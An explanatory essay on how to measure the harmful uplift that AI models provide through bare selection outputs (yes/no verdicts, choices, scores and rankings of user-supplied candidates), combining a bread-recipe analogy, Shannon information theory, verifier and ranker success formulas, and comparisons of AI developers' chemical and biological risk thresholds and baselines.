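# Measuring harmful uplift from AI verification, ranking and selection

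## What selection outputs are and what counts as uplift

Harmful uplift is the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task that comes from adding an AI model to the tools they already had. Most discussion of it concerns models that write dangerous material, such as instructions or computer code. A model that writes no such material can still help by judging material the person brings to it. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have to decide how seriously to take this kind of help, and researchers have to find ways to measure it.

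A harmless case has the same structure. A beginner has ten bread recipes. One works and the other nine give a flat loaf, but the beginner cannot tell which is which by reading them. The beginner shows all ten to a model, which replies "the seventh" without writing, correcting or explaining anything. The beginner follows the seventh recipe and the bread rises.

### Four kinds of answer

That reply is a selection output, an answer that judges material the user supplies and adds no content of its own. Each recipe is a candidate, meaning one of the proposed answers or methods being judged. A selection output takes one of four forms: a yes or no on whether recipe 4 will rise, a choice of one recipe out of the ten, a numerical score for a recipe, or a ranking of all ten.

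A person can often turn one form into another. Scores for all ten recipes yield a ranking, unless some of them tie, and the top recipe in that ranking is a choice. These conversions can lose information. If a score of 8 means that eight loaves in ten come out well, the beginner can tell from it how good the recipe is, but the recipe ranked first could be excellent or only the least bad of the ten.

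If a beginner asks a model which of ten bread recipes will work, "the seventh" is a selection output. "The seventh, because the others have too little yeast" is more than that, because the beginner can now fix the other nine. "The fourth would work with more water" also goes further, since it tells the beginner how to fix a recipe. Models usually give reasons for their choices, so the bare selection output is somewhat idealised, but it is useful for separating the value of the model's judgement from the value of whatever else it writes.

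The four forms correspond roughly to two jobs, verification and ranking. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes the two in a study of what happens when a language model makes many attempts at a programming problem and another process decides which attempt to keep. A verifier accepts or rejects candidates one at a time, while a ranker compares several candidates and orders them or names the best. A person, a program or a model can do either job.

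The difference between a verifier and a ranker matters when every candidate on the list is bad. A verifier can reject all ten recipes, so the beginner knows to look for another, while a ranker that always names a best recipe will name one even if all ten fail. A verifier also lets the user keep submitting new candidates until one passes. How well this works depends on the verifier. A proof checker, which tests every step of a mathematical proof by computer, does not accept wrong proofs. Stroebl and colleagues contrast it with unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) and language models acting as judges, both of which sometimes pass wrong answers.

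The labels overlap in practice. Many rankers are reward models, which developers train to score answers, and Stroebl and colleagues note that some researchers also call reward models verifiers. Looking at what a system does with its candidates is safer than relying on its name.

### Uplift and its baseline

Whether "the seventh" helped the beginner depends on what the beginner could have done without it. That comparison point is the baseline: what the person could do without the model, for example with internet search alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a simple ratio:

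U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it as without it. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic has used the same ratio in its uplift studies.

Suppose the beginner has flour for one loaf. A blind guess succeeds one time in ten, and a model that always names the right recipe makes success certain, so U is 10. If the beginner also has a cookbook that narrows the ten recipes to two, the unaided chance rises to one half and U falls to 2. If they instead have flour for ten loaves and two free weeks, they can bake every recipe and are bound to find the good one, so U is 1, although the model would still save them four and a half failed loaves on average. The model and its answer are the same in all three cases, so a figure for uplift means little without a stated baseline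 and a definition of success.

To find out where a gain comes from, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three study conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-alone condition helps show whether the person is merely passing on the model's work. A second ratio, S, is the joint performance divided by the better of the two solo performances. In the one-loaf kitchen, a model that only picks recipes produces no bread by itself, so S is also 10. The gain comes entirely from combining the user's candidates with the model's judgement, so testing the model alone would miss it.

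The ratio U can't be calculated when nobody succeeds without the model, because that would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made something newly possible, and they want such cases to get the closest scrutiny. This is a reasonable alarm, but it doesn't show how large the uplift is. A model that raises people's chance of success from zero to one in a hundred gets the same infinite value as a model that raises it to ninety in a hundred.

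Small trials make this worse. If twenty beginners bake without help and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If six of twenty succeed with the model, the computed ratio is infinite, but the true ratio could be little more than 2.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate a zero baseline with a novice who asks for complete instructions, but someone who asks for a selection already has candidates. If one of them is right and the person can carry it out, even a blind guess sometimes succeeds, so the baseline is above zero and the ratio U is finite. If none of them is right, the chance of success is zero even with perfect selection, so U is undefined.

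U is a ratio, so it works for quantities with a true zero, such as the number of good loaves, but not for judges' marks. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 gives a U of 2, but if the same five marks are numbered from 0 to 4, the same improvement gives a U of 3. This limits an advantage that Vaccaro and colleagues see in U, which is that it has no units and so lets researchers compare tasks with different measures, including subjective scores for quality. Reporting the two underlying results next to the ratio avoids most of the problem.

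### Harmful text and helped people

Selection outputs raise special questions largely because safety tests don't routinely measure uplift. Most tests examine what a model writes. Benchmarks score a model's replies to a fixed set of questions. Human raters mark outputs; Vaccaro and colleagues cite an exercise in which Google asked experts whether its Gemini models had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions. Red teams, who deliberately try to draw harmful material out of a model, tend to stop once they have it, and their reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could have managed with a search engine. None of these exercises measures how much further a person gets with the model's help.

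When a model's whole answer is "the seventh," a rater who reads only that answer has no harmful content to grade. A rater who sees the whole conversation could object to the request, but still wouldn't know whether the answer made any difference to the person who asked. Tests of content can also overstate uplift, because a page of alarming text gives none if it is wrong or already widely available. Vaccaro and colleagues want the field to move from asking "Does the model ever emit dangerous content?" to asking how much more harm the model enables its users to do.

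Developers set risk thresholds, the levels of capability at which they say stronger protections become necessary. They already word these thresholds in terms of people and what those people could achieve.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, which covers weapons of known types, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. The test is whether a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could do with the model what would otherwise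 require "one of a small number of world-leading specialists", where a small number means something like hundreds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

The CB-2 definition is directly relevant to selection, because Anthropic lists "verification and validation" among the work that the specialist would otherwise do. The expertise that a model might replace therefore includes checking candidates as well as inventing them. The phrase should not be read too broadly, because verification and validation in technical work usually involve experiments, and a chatbot's approval is at best a prediction of what an experiment would find. The threshold also concerns a whole project from design to use, so a model that could only select would not reach it.

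OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with what would have happened without the model, that enables them to create known threats. A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the full production cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but in November it still grouped its biological tests under High and Critical in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

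Vaccaro and colleagues quote an earlier promise by Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, to track assistance with "high impact cyber attacks", which is not directly comparable to the other two companies' biological thresholds.

The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares a novice who has a model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues would give the comparison group the search engines and other resources that people typically have now. A baseline fixed in the past has the advantage of capturing cumulative gains. If it moved forward with every release, each new model could show a small gain over the last while the total kept growing. A current baseline measures only what a model adds today. The same selection output could therefore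 count as large uplift against OpenAI's 2021 baseline and as almost none against a rival chatbot that gives the same answer.

These definitions don't specify what form the help takes, so "significantly help" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance" could in principle cover a one-word answer if it made enough difference. But the companies' assessments are not designed to isolate such answers. Anthropic explains that it prefers to study whether a model can assist people through long tasks with many steps, rather than single prompts and replies. This is sensible for judging overall danger, but a finding of uplift then leaves unclear how much of it came from selection and how much from everything else the model wrote.

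### Two intuitions about short answers

Many people first think that a one-word answer cannot matter much, because it contains almost no information. A beginner who is told "the seventh" learns nothing about yeast or ovens, and already had everything needed to make the bread in the recipes. Someone with no recipes could do nothing with the answer. For a difficult task, a person who can assemble ten serious candidates has presumably done much of the work already, and may be able to choose among them without help. On this view, safeguards should apply to the content itself, and a model that declines to write instructions has withheld nearly everything of value.

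Others start from the everyday work of experts. Recipes are easy to find, but a master baker who picks one out of ten can save a beginner weeks of failed loaves. The baker can give such a short answer because of years of earlier learning. Anthropic's thresholds are closer to this view. In the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic calls rare expert talent "the limiting factor" in developing novel weapons. OpenAI has begun to test a related kind of judgement. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory evaluation in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. Anthropic also reports that expert testers listed ranking candidates among Claude Mythos 5's strengths, though the company judged the model weak at open-ended ideation.

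Still, expertise in these documents means much more than picking from a list. A specialist can also recognize when every option is wrong, propose another, and explain why an earlier attempt failed. The scarcity of experts is evidence that these skills are valuable together, but it is weaker evidence for the value of selection alone, which can be expressed in one word.

The disagreement is partly about whether to measure how much an answer contains or how much it changes a person's chances of success. A very short answer can still be decisive, depending more on the task than on the answer. If testing a candidate takes little time or material, a person can select by trial and error, and the model mostly saves time. If each attempt takes a year's work or the last of the flour, a reliable choice may help more than another ten recipes. If the beginner has no oven, it makes no difference which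 recipe the model picks.

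## How many bits a yes, a choice, a score or a ranking can carry

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding work of information theory, provides an exact measure of the information in a short answer. Shannon treated every message as one selection from a set of possible messages. For the beginner with ten recipes, "the seventh" is one of ten possible replies. Shannon deliberately left out what messages mean, so a count of bits does not measure harm.

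### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an answer can distinguish, so three bits can distinguish eight. An answer that picks out one of M equally likely possibilities therefore carries log₂ M bits, where log₂ M is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to M. One of Shannon's examples is the digit wheel in a desk calculator, which has ten positions and so stores about 3⅓ bits.

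Often some possibilities are likelier than others. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an unknown, measured in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If a contestant gives the four options in a quiz question probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) uses the same probabilities for a patient's possible illnesses and explains entropy as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find the answer. If the contestant asks about the options in order from most to least likely, one question is enough half the time, two are needed a quarter of the time, and three are needed otherwise, which averages 1.75. The entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four options, if the contestant considered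 them all equally likely, and zero if the contestant were certain of the answer.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which a reply reduces uncertainty about an unknown. If a friend who knows the quiz answer names it, the mutual information is the full 1.75 bits. If the friend says only whether the most likely option is right, the mutual information is 1 bit, and on average 0.75 bits of uncertainty remain.

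Real tests usually do much worse than the well-informed friend. Benish works through a study of 1,057 patients examined for deep vein clots, 190 of whom had one. Before any test, the uncertainty about whether a patient had a clot was 0.68 bits. A blood test with a positive or negative result reduced it by 0.125 bits on average, less than a fifth of what a perfect test would have removed.

That figure applies only to those patients, and the same test would give a different one in a group where half the people had clots. Channel capacity removes this dependence because it is the most mutual information one answer can carry under any prior beliefs. Shannon defined it for a noisy line between a sender and a receiver. When a model selects among candidates, the facts about the candidates are the message sent, the model's answer is the message received, and the model's mistakes are the noise.

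### The ceiling for each kind of answer

If a model never makes a mistake, the capacity of its answer depends only on how many different answers it can give. A yes or no can carry at most 1 bit, a choice among n candidates at most log₂ n bits, and a score at most log₂ of the number of levels on its scale. A full ranking has n candidates for first place, n − 1 for second, and so on, which gives n! possible orders and a ceiling of log₂(n!) bits. The ceilings for the ten recipes are as follows.

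| Answer | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on one recipe | 2 | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 5 for one recipe | 5 | 2.3 |
| Choice of one recipe | 10 | 3.3 |
| Score from 0 to 100 for one recipe | 101 | 6.7 |
| Yes or no on each recipe | 1,024 | 10 |
| Full ranking | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Score from 1 to 5 for each recipe | 9,765,625 | 23.2 |

If the model can also reply "none of them" when asked to choose from ten options, it has eleven possible answers, and the maximum information its reply can carry rises only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5 bits.

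An answer also can't remove more uncertainty than the questioner has. If the beginner knows that exactly one of the ten recipes works but has no idea which, the uncertainty is 3.3 bits. A flawless ranking puts that recipe first. The order of the other nine accounts for the remaining 18.5 bits, which could only be about other matters, such as which of the bad recipes is worst. Ten flawless verdicts, nine of them "no", would also carry 3.3 bits.

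A ranking of the ten recipes can carry more than twice as many bits as ten verdicts, but it can still give the beginner less information about which recipes work. Suppose instead that each recipe has a separate, even chance of working, so any number from none to ten could be good. The beginner now has 10 bits of uncertainty, and ten correct verdicts remove all of it. A ranking that places every good recipe above every bad one removes only about 7.3 bits, because it doesn't show where the good ones stop.

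A finer scoring scale does not always produce finer judgements. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models score pairs of replies to see which reply each model preferred. Going from 9 levels to 99 raises the most information a score can carry from 3.2 bits to 6.6. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave both replies the same score slightly more often on the 99-level scale, in 20 percent of cases compared with 17 percent. For a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell from 35 percent to 24 percent.

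A one-token reply can carry far more than one bit. A token is the unit in which a language model writes, usually a word or part of a word, and the model picks each one from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the vocabulary of those two models as 201,088 tokens, so a single freely chosen token could carry up to 17.6 bits. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares how current models divide up text, lists a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens for Google's Gemma 4, which raises the limit to 18 bits. A reply is limited to 1 bit only if the model must choose between two permitted replies. Without that restriction, a one-token reply need not be a selection output at all, since a reply such as "Paris" to an open quiz question gives the user content they did not have.

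### What mistakes cost

These ceilings assume a model that is never wrong. A model could instead shuffle the ten recipes at random and present the result as a ranking. The list would look like an expert's and would still take 21.8 bits to write down. But the mutual information between the list and the truth about the recipes would be zero.

Between the extremes, information falls faster than accuracy. Shannon's example is a line that transmits 1,000 binary digits a second, of which 1 in 100 arrives wrong. The line carries 919 bits of information a second. Subtracting the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon also considers a line so noisy that the output is unrelated to the input. Half the digits would still arrive correct by luck, so subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second, even though the line carries no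 information.

A yes/no answer that is equally reliable on good and bad candidates has a capacity of 1 − H(e) bits, where e is the error rate and H(e) is the entropy of a two-way question whose outcomes have probabilities e and 1 − e.

| Share of answers that are right | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |

A yes-or-no verdict that is right 80 percent of the time carries at most 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The figure rises again as accuracy falls below 50 percent, because a person who knows that a model is always wrong can reverse its answers.

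The condition about equal reliability matters because accuracy alone doesn't determine how many bits a verdict carries. If half of all recipes are good, a model that approves 60 percent of the good ones and none of the bad ones is still right 80 percent of the time. But its verdicts now carry about 0.40 bits each, because a "yes" from this model guarantees that the recipe is good.

A choice loses a smaller share of its information than a yes or no does at the same error rate. If exactly one of the ten recipes works and the model names it 80 percent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other nine, Shannon's formula for such cases gives about 2.0 bits out of a possible 3.3. Being right 80 percent of the time is more informative when a blind guess succeeds one time in ten than when it succeeds one time in two.

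### When success is rare

A perfect verdict carries a full bit only if the candidate had an even chance of being good. A bicycle lock with three wheels has 1,000 possible codes, and trying one is a perfect yes/no check. Almost every try fails, so a failure yields only about 0.0014 bits. A success yields log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because it identifies the code. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the average is 0.011 bits per try.

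If the owner could ask someone who knows the code to name it, the answer would always carry the full 10 bits, roughly 870 times the average from a check on one code. When successes are rare, it therefore matters a great deal whether a model judges one candidate or picks from the whole list. The gap narrows when a person can ask repeatedly, because the small amounts of information add up.

When good answers are rare, a fallible check loses much more of its value than a perfect one. If a model judges 1,000 recipes, of which one works, and its verdict is right 80 percent of the time on good and bad recipes alike, it will approve about 200 of the 999 bad ones. A "yes" raises the chance that a recipe is good from 0.1 percent to only 0.4 percent. The average verdict carries 0.0012 bits, about a tenth of what a perfect check provides. A "yes" carries about 0.004 bits, compared with about 10 from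 a perfect check.

Subtracting the entropy after a particular answer from the entropy before it can give a badly wrong measure of the information in that answer. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, a review of its use in medical testing, describes an objection that Asch and colleagues raised in 1990. If a positive test moves the probability of disease from 0.1 to 0.9, the entropy is the same at both values, so the subtraction gives zero even though the doctor's view has reversed. Asch and colleagues blamed information theory and proposed using the difference between the two probabilities instead.

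Benish's method avoids the problem and still measures information in bits. It uses relative entropy, which compares the probability of each possibility before and after the answer, so it captures a change of mind even when the remaining uncertainty is just as large. For the move from 0.1 to 0.9, it gives about 2.5 bits. Averaged over all the answers a test might give, relative entropy equals the mutual information. In the blood clot study, a result that proved a clot would provide 2.48 bits and one that ruled it out would provide 0.29, because clots were the less common outcome. The average for a perfect test is again 0.68 bits.

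The same arithmetic applies to training language models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward only if its final answer is right. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that such a reward supplies a roughly constant amount of information per attempt, even when the attempt runs to thousands of tokens. The article counts one bit per attempt, which gives 320,000 bits for a training run of 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. That total is best read as an upper limit, since every reward carries a full bit only if the model has an even chance on every problem. Length doesn't raise the limit for a user either, even one who submits a forty-page plan and gets back a single "no".

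Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, start from the fact that a pass-or-fail reward carries the most information when half of the attempts succeed. It then carries 1 bit, compared with 0.81 when two in eight succeed and 0.54 when one in eight does. Their training method steers problems' success rates towards one half by starting some attempts partway through an earlier success or failure. With this method, two models reached about the standard method's best score on a software benchmark 1.55 and 2.01 times as fast. Part of the speed-up came from reusing text that the models would otherwise have generated, so it is not a clean test of the entropy argument.

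### What displayed confidence adds

A model can state its confidence along with its verdict, and "yes, 95 percent" may carry more information than "yes". Suppose a model's verdicts are right 80 percent of the time, on recipes that have an even chance of working, but half of the verdicts are right 95 percent of the time and the other half only 65 percent. A beginner who sees only the verdicts can't tell the two kinds apart and gets an average of 0.28 bits from each. If the model also shows which kind each verdict is, the average rises to 0.39 bits, even though the verdicts are the same. The limit is still 1 bit, however precisely the model states its confidence, because that is all the uncertainty there is about whether a single recipe works.

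Doctors lose information in the same way when they reduce a measurement to "positive" or "negative". In Benish's hypothetical test, where readings overlap heavily between healthy and ill people, the exact reading carries 0.106 bits on average and the best single cut-off carries 0.071, about a third less. Reducing heart-stress readings from six categories to two lost a similar share across most starting probabilities.

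Language models produce a graded measurement of this kind before every verdict. Before a model writes "yes", it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and some developers let programmers see the highest of these probabilities. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call a sampled yes or no a "one-bit degradation" of the underlying probability. They had three small open models solve maths problems and then judge their own solutions. For a pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the model gave the correct one a higher probability of "yes" 70 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model and the problems. Gulati and Wunder left the bare verdict out of their main comparison because it produces so many ties, so their results do not show exactly how much more information the probability carried.

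Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring that difference. They compared a model's single most likely score or preference with the average of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two replies tied on the nine-level scale, the averages still pointed to the better reply 72 percent of the time, against the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they captured a real preference that the single scores missed. When the models wrote out their reasoning before scoring, the probabilities bunched more tightly around one score, and averaging helped less.

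How accurate the confidence figures must be depends on their use. To pick the best of ten recipes, the beginner needs only the right order, which doesn't change if the model inflates every figure in the same way. Someone deciding whether to risk the last of the flour on one recipe needs recipes rated 95 percent to work about 95 times in 100.

Even the probabilities leave out some of what a model has computed. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier to read the judge's internal activity and predict whether each solution was correct. When they flagged the 5 percent of solutions that looked most doubtful, the classifier caught more of the errors than the judge's own probability in all six combinations of model and problem set, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. Ordinary chatbot users could not get this gain because they lack access to the model's internals. When Gulati and Wunder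 trained the classifier on one set of problems and used it on the other, with some technical settings also changed, the judge's own probability predicted better in five cases out of six.

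## How a verifier or ranker raises the chance of success

How often a person succeeds by following a verdict depends on the number of bits in the verdict, how many candidates the person has, and how good those candidates are. The arithmetic comes from research on language models, where developers face the bread beginner's problem on a large scale. They have a model attempt a question many times and must then submit one attempt. They succeed only if at least one attempt is correct and they select a correct one.

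Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate is correct. If the beginner collects N recipes that each work with probability p, independently of the others, the coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10 percent, the coverage of twenty recipes is 88 percent.

### Choosing among accepted candidates

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a simple way of choosing. The user picks at random among the candidates that a verifier accepts. If it accepts none, the result counts as a failure. The verifier has a true positive rate τ, the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and a false positive rate f, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. For a single candidate, the chance of being both correct and accepted is

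a = τp

and the chance of being accepted at all, rightly or wrongly, is

s = τp + f(1 − p)

The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the chance of success:

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The ratio a/s stays the same whether the verifier accepts one recipe or eight. Iyengar proves this by treating the candidates as if they arrived in random order. Picking at random among the accepted ones is then equivalent to taking the first one accepted, and the rejections before it have no bearing on whether it is correct. A beginner who stops at the first "yes" therefore has the same chance of success as one who has every candidate judged and then picks at random from those accepted.

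If each recipe has a 10 percent chance of working, and a model accepts 90 percent of the good recipes and 10 percent of the bad ones, then a is 0.09 and s is 0.18. With twenty recipes, the beginner's chance of a good loaf rises from 10 percent for a blind pick to about 49 percent. With a second model that accepts just as many good recipes but only 1 percent of the bad ones, the chance rises to about 80 percent. Relative to a blind pick, the uplift ratio U is about 4.9 for the first model and 8 for the second.

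| Recipes | Coverage | Success, f = 10% | Success, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 80% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 91% |

With a single recipe, the verifier slightly lowers the chance of success, because it can't offer a better alternative and one time in ten it rejects a recipe that would have worked. Iyengar found the same effect, but much larger, in data from AI agents that repair faults in real software. When an agent made one attempt per fault, it fixed 32.5 percent of the faults. Discarding the attempts that an AI verifier rated below 0.5 cut this to 25.1 percent.

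False acceptances do little damage on short lists. Iyengar proves that they lower the chance of success by at most N times f, where N is the number of candidates and f is the verifier's false positive rate. With five recipes and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the loss is at most five percentage points, and in the bread example it is under one. As the list grows, the verifier has more chances to accept a bad candidate, and its false positive rate becomes the main influence on the result.

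### The ceiling

In the table, success with the first model levels off at 50 percent, even though the list almost certainly contains a good recipe by then. The limit is a/s, the share of accepted recipes that are good, which is 50 percent for the first model and 91 percent for the second. Once the verifier is almost certain to accept at least one recipe, a longer list adds good and bad acceptances in the same proportion.

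Selection can't raise the chance of success above coverage, which is the chance that the list contains at least one good recipe. A perfect verifier reaches that limit. Coverage is therefore the main limit for a person with a short list of poor candidates, but as the list grows, the verifier's mistakes become the main limit.

The ceiling falls quickly as good candidates become rarer. If one candidate in a thousand is right and the verifier is right 80 percent of the time, the ceiling is 0.4 percent, even with unlimited candidates. That is the same as the chance that any single candidate the verifier accepts is right.

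The two kinds of mistake have different effects. If a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, the success rate can still approach 100 percent even when it rejects most of the correct ones, because checking more candidates makes up for the rejections. Stroebl and colleagues make this point about proof checkers, which may fail to confirm a valid proof. This requires a supply of new candidates, which a language model can provide cheaply. A person who has ten recipes and cannot get more loses any good one that the verifier rejects.

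In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) derive the same ceiling in a different way. They measure a verifier by Youden's index, J = τ − f, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts good and bad candidates equally often. If a model keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one, the verifier closes pJ/s of the gap between the model's unaided success rate and 100 percent. In the first bread example, that is 44 percent of a 90-point gap, or 40 points, which raises the beginner's chance of success from 10 percent to 50 percent. The verifier accepts one in every 1/s candidates on average, so the beginner needs between five and six recipes with the first verifier and about ten with the stricter one.

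Mukherjee and colleagues also study the effect of a limit on how far selection can shift a model's answers from those it would normally give. As the limit loosens, the gap between the actual result and the best one the limit allows first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally levels off.

All of this assumes that candidates are independent for a given task. Iyengar notes that duplicates and near-duplicates break this assumption and may bias the predictions, especially for long lists. For example, twenty recipes copied from the same faulty cookbook offer little more coverage than one.

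### Ranking by top score

Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Iyengar proves that as the list of candidates grows, the success rate of this method approaches the precision at the top of the scale, meaning the share of top-scored candidates that are correct. This limit may be higher or lower than a/s.

Suppose two models both score recipes as low, medium or high, and that 10 percent of recipes work. Each model scores 4 percent of recipes high and 14 percent medium, and half of the recipes in those two groups combined work. The two models are equally useful to a user who picks at random from the combined groups. But 90 percent of the recipes that the first model scores high work, compared with 30 percent for the second, perhaps because the second model gives higher scores to confidently written recipes.

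If the beginner always takes a recipe with the highest score, the chance of success with the first model rises from 67 percent with twenty recipes to 89 percent with a hundred. With the second model, it falls from 40 percent to 30 percent, because a longer list is more likely to contain one of the recipes that the model overrates.

Real scorers vary in this way from subject to subject. Iyengar examined Weaver, a 2025 system that combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers. On MATH-500, which contains 500 competition mathematics problems, Weaver's top-scored answer was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81 percent when yes-or-no AI judges made the selection. On GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, Weaver's top choice was right about 43 percent of the time, while a single call to one randomly chosen judge gave 46 to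 49 percent. A scorer's record in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how accurate its top choices will be in chemistry or biology.

Always picking the top-scoring option also loses the warning a verifier provides when it rejects everything. In the twenty-recipe example, the stricter verifier leads to a good loaf 80 percent of the time and a bad one 8 percent of the time, and it rejects every recipe the other 12 percent. The looser one leads to a good loaf 49 percent of the time and a bad one equally often.

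### How far selection lags in mathematics

Math problems are convenient for measuring the gap between coverage and selection because researchers can check the final answers. In one public collection, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, attempted each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 10,000 times. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the attempts, reached 98 percent, but Iyengar reports that majority voting, which submits the most common answer, was right on only about 43 percent.

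Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why voting stops improving with more attempts. With enough attempts, the most common answer is almost certain to be the one the model is most likely to give. If a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, voting will probably fail, and more attempts make failure more likely, even though coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) rises towards 100 percent. Voting accuracy across a benchmark therefore settles at the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

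They measured it on MATH-500 with an even smaller Llama model and 256 attempts per problem. Coverage reached 88 percent, but voting levelled off at 45 percent after about 64 attempts. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, so voting succeeded mostly on problems where a minority of attempts were right but the wrong answers were scattered.

The gap between coverage and voting depends heavily on the model and the problems. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, Bay and Yearick found 100 percent coverage for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Voting reached 87 percent for the smaller model and 97 percent for the larger one. Current models are much stronger than either, so these figures are better evidence of how the gap arises than of its size today.

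Voting would not help the beginner with ten different recipes, because it needs several candidates to agree. But the gap between voting accuracy and coverage shows how much a judge that can recognise a correct answer could improve on voting. A user whose candidates already include a good one needs only a way to recognise it.

Coverage also depends on how difficulty varies between tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average MATH problem on 27 percent of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96 percent coverage. Iyengar calculates 61 percent from the actual solve rates. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. An average success rate can therefore overstate the chance that a modest number of attempts will solve the hardest tasks.

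### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking more judges can lower the false positive rate. If three judges each accept a bad recipe 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them accepts it only 2.8 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they learned from the same faulty cookbook, the majority still accepts it 10 percent of the time.

Real AI judges are closer to the second case. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, all assessed by the same eight AI judges. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Bay and Yearick cite a separate measurement by Kohli, in which the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of about 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, k voters with correlation ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine judges were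 equivalent to about two.

Adding votes can even lower the ceiling. A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges believe, so it helps when most of them recognise a good answer and hurts when a bad one fools most of them. Iyengar shows that the ceiling falls exactly when extra votes increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

On MATH-500, using a majority of nine judge calls instead of one call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent (a factor of 1.05) and of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent (a factor of 1.03). Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61 percent of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved and overall success changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes were less uniform, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

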